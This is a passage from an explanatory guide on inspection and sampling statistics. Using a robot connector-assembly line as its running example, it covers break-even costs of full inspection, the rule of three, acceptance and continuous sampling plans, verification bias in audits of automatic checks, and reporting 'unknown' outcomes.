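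Even a case with a known total may not give a usable rate. By the A-Lab authors' count, 4 of their 40 reported successes (10%) remain unproven. Leeman and colleagues argued that the evidence for at least 40 of their 43 compounds (93%) could support the opposite conclusion. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of success and standards of proof. Neither figure would apply to a laboratory with other equipment and targets.

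Erosion or leakage affected the joints between Shuttle booster sections on 7 of 23 inspected flights, or 30%. Engineers could calculate that rate, and see its connection with temperature, because they had also examined the boosters from the 16 flights with undamaged joints.

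## Choosing what to inspect, when and how often

Engineers took apart and examined the Shuttle's boosters after nearly every flight. But a factory that makes 10,000 connectors a week cannot unplug every one to look at its pins, so someone has to decide which to inspect and how closely.

### When it pays to inspect everything

Inspecting every task saves money when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·R

where p is the chance of a bad outcome, d is the share of bad outcomes that the check detects, L is the loss avoided by catching one, c is the cost of the check, a is its false rejection rate, and R is the cost of rejecting good work. The left side is the average saving per task, and the right side is the average cost.

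Suppose a bad connector costs the factory $200 if it leaves the building. A check costs $0.50, detects 90% of bad connectors and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, and each wrong rejection costs $10. If 1% of connectors are bad, checking saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $200 = $1.80 per connector and costs $0.50 + 0.99 × 0.02 × $10 = $0.70. If only 0.2% are bad, the saving falls to $0.36 while the cost stays at $0.70. Checking breaks even at a defect rate of 0.39%, or about one connector in 257.

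The defect rate at which checking every connector pays depends heavily on the loss a bad one could cause. If a bad connector could disable a machine and cost $20,000, checking all of them would pay even if only one in 26,000 were bad.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming published a simpler version in 1986. Michel Baudin explains on his blog (2017) that Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one, and advised inspecting everything if the defect rate was above that ratio and nothing if it was below. In the connector example the ratio is 0.25%, which is lower than 0.39% because it leaves out missed defects and false rejections.

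### What a clean sample proves

To use either version, the factory has to know its defect rate, which it can estimate by inspecting connectors at random. If a fraction p is bad, the chance that n random connectors are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 connectors, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A factory that finds no defects in 300 random inspections can therefore be 95% confident that its defect rate is below about 1%.

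A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n after n tests without a failure. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) applies it to 30 tests without a failure, which show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. To be confident that the rate is below the 0.39% break-even point, the factory would need about 770 clean inspections, or about 860 if the check detects 90% of defects. One defect in 300 inspections would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

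The check also wrongly rejects 2% of good connectors, so it would reject about 6 of 300 even if all of them were good. Someone has to examine those 6 more closely before concluding that the sample has no bad connectors.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, advises asking how thorough the search was before relying on a count of zero. Pulling on the cable seldom reveals a small crack in a housing, so 300 successful pull tests are almost no evidence that the housings are uncracked.

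### Sampling while the defect rate can change

At a defect rate of 0.2%, the cost rule favours inspecting nothing. But the rate can change while the completion signal stays the same, for example when a gripper wears or a new batch of housings arrives. Papadakis, who tested Deming's criterion on cases from manufacturing, points out that the criterion assumes the factory monitors the process continuously and that no batches were made while the process was out of control. Random sampling provides some of that monitoring. In several of the cases, the process never improved enough for the factory to stop inspecting everything.

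The traditional method is acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used it for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. It suits tests that are destructive, expensive or slow.

But a published sampling plan may be too lenient for a particular product. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan in which an inspector tests 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if no more than 3 are defective. Fewer than 8% of batches with 5% defective items would pass, but about 97% of batches with 1% defective items would. At that 1% defect rate, inspecting every connector in the example would save $1.10 per connector.

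Connectors also leave the robot one at a time, not in batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes a plan for this kind of production that Harold Dodge published in 1943. Inspectors check every item until they have found i good ones in a row. They then check only a fraction f, chosen at random, until they find a defect, when they go back to checking everything. If the defect rate p is constant, the long-run share of items they inspect is

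f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With f at 10%, the choice of i makes a large difference.

| Defect rate | Share inspected if i = 100 | Share inspected if i = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 23% |
| 1% | 23% | 94% |
| 3% | 70% | Nearly 100% |

The longer run suits the connector better because full inspection is worthwhile at a 1% defect rate but not at 0.2%. As Hryniewicz notes, the plan's drawback is that a single defect triggers full inspection, so staff may have to change their routine often. A later version requires full inspection only if another defect soon follows the first, but it gives less protection when quality suddenly worsens.

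The fraction f determines how quickly inspectors notice a change. Suppose the defect rate jumps to 5%. With 10% sampling, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a bad connector within the next 600 made. With 2% sampling, about 3,000 must be made before they have the same chance.

### Why inspecting only suspicious tasks is not enough

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 connectors made in a week are bad, and 10 of those are among the 500 that had an unusual force curve during insertion. Inspecting all 500 is worth the money, because 2% of them are bad. But these inspections don't reveal the overall defect rate, which is 0.2%. Applying the 2% to the whole week's work would overestimate the rate tenfold, and assuming that all the other connectors were good would give an estimate of 0.1%, half the true rate.

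The factory can instead inspect the suspicious connectors and a random sample of the ordinary ones, then weight each result by the size of its group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this approach on language models' answers to exam questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. The stated confidence was often wrong, but random samples from every group still gave an accurate overall score. With 200 answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when sample sizes were proportional to group sizes, and 4.6 points when every group's sample was the same size.

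Inspecting mostly suspicious cases also makes an automatic check look better than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, in which doctors use a biopsy to confirm a scan result.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
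|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a miss rate of 9%. Scaling the counts up to all the patients gives about 67 detected out of 117, a miss rate of 43%. This corrected estimate is uncertain because it depends on just 5 cases found among patients with normal scans. If doctors had found only 2, the estimated miss rate would have been 23%.

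Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, built a program that flags physics errors in simulated robot tests, such as a can that shoots out of a basket after the robot has placed it correctly. For one set of 4,800 attempts, a researcher watched 100 flagged attempts and 100 random unflagged ones, and found one error that the program had missed. From these results, they estimated that the program catches 84% of such errors. A second miss in the unflagged sample would have lowered the estimate to about 72%.

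A check on the connectors would need an even larger audit. If the check catches 18 of the week's 20 bad connectors, its true miss rate is 10%. A random audit of 300 accepted connectors would probably find no bad ones. But by the rule of three, up to 1% of the accepted connectors, or about 98, could be bad, so the audit could not rule out a miss rate as high as 84%.

Planting known failures gives a faster answer. Staff could leave 60 connectors unlatched and mix them in with the others. If the check rejects all 60, its miss rate for open latches is probably below 5%. This test covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant, while a random audit can turn up others. The factory should repeat both the test and the audit after changing the check or retraining the robot's policy, because Guan and colleagues found that a better policy can leave failures that are harder to detect.

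### A schedule for the connector

For a line that makes 10,000 connectors a week, the inspections could look like this.

| When | Inspection | How many | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before insertion | Photograph the pins and the housing | All | Shows whether damage was already there |
| One second after release | Check the latch from a second camera angle | All | Open latches, connectors that spring back |
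| Straight afterwards | Pull with a set force | A random 10%, and any doubtful ones | Latches that look closed but do not hold |
| Each week | Unplug, examine the pins and test the contacts | 60 at random | Bent pins |
| A month later | Examine under magnification and pull again | 30 at random | Cracks that have grown |
| Each week | Run a fixed accuracy test with an external instrument | The robot | Wear |

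Checking every latch with a camera saves money because each picture is cheap. Suppose the camera check costs $0.05 and has the same error rates as the $0.50 check. At a defect rate of 0.2%, it saves $0.36 per connector for a total cost of $0.25, of which $0.20 comes from false rejections. The factory would therefore gain more by making the check more accurate than by making it cheaper.

Once the camera check has removed 90% of the bad connectors, about 0.02% of those it accepts are bad, and a $0.50 pull test on every connector would lose money. The random pull tests are meant to detect changes, such as a camera that has moved. If 1,000 pull tests in a week find no failures, the rate of latches that don't hold is probably below about 0.3%. After a confirmed failure, a repair, a software update or a new batch of parts, inspectors would pull every connector until 500 in a row had held.

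The smaller samples can reveal only common problems. If 30 inspected housings have no cracks, the crack rate could still be as high as 10%. At 30 a month, it would take ten months without a crack to lower that limit to 1%, provided nothing else changed.

When a robot fails an accuracy test, all the work it has done since the previous test is suspect. With weekly tests, that could be 10,000 connectors, so the factory needs to keep their records and be able to trace them. If recalling a week's production would be too expensive, the factory should test the robot more often.

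### When inspection slows the work or harms the parts

If a pull test takes three seconds, testing every connector adds three seconds to each cycle. Testing 10% adds 0.3 seconds on average, and a separate station could do the tests without holding up the robot. c should include the cost of any lost production.

The calculation should also include harm from the test. If one pull in 1,000 weakens a good latch that later causes a $200 failure, this adds $0.20 to the cost of each test and raises the break-even defect rate from 0.39% to 0.5%. If a test destroys a $20 part, inspecting every part would make sense only if more than about 11% were bad, so the factory has to sample.

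To find out whether the pull weakens latches, the factory can include both pulled and unpulled connectors in the monthly re-inspection. With only 15 of each a month, it would notice only severe harm, so it should combine the results over many months.

### When the check and the completion signal disagree

The most common disagreement will be over connectors that the robot reports as complete but the camera check rejects. In a typical week the check rejects 218 connectors, but only 18 are bad. Scrapping all of them would waste 200 good connectors, while trusting the robot would let the 18 bad ones through. The robot should not automatically try again either, because reinserting a good connector can damage it.

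The system should set these connectors aside, save their readings and run a test that can fail for other reasons, such as the pull test. If that test catches 90% of the bad connectors and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, and its errors are independent of the camera's, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Pull test on the 218 rejected connectors | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
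| Fails | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Holds | 2 | 196 | 1% |

Even the connectors that hold are defective more often than average. Their defect rate is about 1%, which is above the break-even point, so another $0.50 check that could find the remaining faults would pay for itself.

Sometimes the robot instead reports a failure although the latch looks closed. Completion signals can mark good work as failed, as some of the goal tests that Song and colleagues audited did, so a reported failure deserves the same extra test.

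Whoever settles a disagreement between the signal and the check should judge the connector without relying on the logic of either. Song and colleagues gave their VLM reviewer the instruction, the pictures and the goal test's verdict, but never the test's code. They also kept the scenes that exposed each defect and tested the repaired versions on them. A factory can do the same by saving the images and readings from every settled case and running each new version of its check on them.

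### When "unknown" is the right report

A check should report "unknown" when the evidence cannot distinguish success from failure, for example because a cable hides the latch, an image is missing or a reading falls between the limits for passing and failing. Many automated judges cannot report "unknown" and tend to accept doubtful cases. Navasardyan and colleagues tested one that counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole but turned it only halfway.

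Before a step that cannot be undone, such as sealing the housing, the robot should wait for better evidence, as Perseverance did before sealing its second sample tube. If the next step is reversible, the connector can move on, labeled for review by a person or for the pull test.

Unknown results also have to stay in the totals. Suppose 960 of 1,000 connectors pass, 15 fail and 25 are unknown. The failure rate is then between 1.5% and 4.0%, depending on how many of the 25 are bad. Leaving out the unknowns would give 1.5%, the most favourable figure. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026), a study of robots that learn from their own records, keeps unverified entries in the total and does not count unaudited ones as correct. Zhou and colleagues calculated a similar range for one robot policy because physics errors may have decided 59 of its 260 attempts. Its reported success rate was 83.1%, but the true rate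 could have been anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends publishing the share of attempts that an automatic judge scored, the judge's error rate for each type of failure, and the errors that remained after people reviewed the rest. The factory should also plot its share of unknowns each week, because a dirty lens or a cable in a new position could raise it before the failure rate changes.
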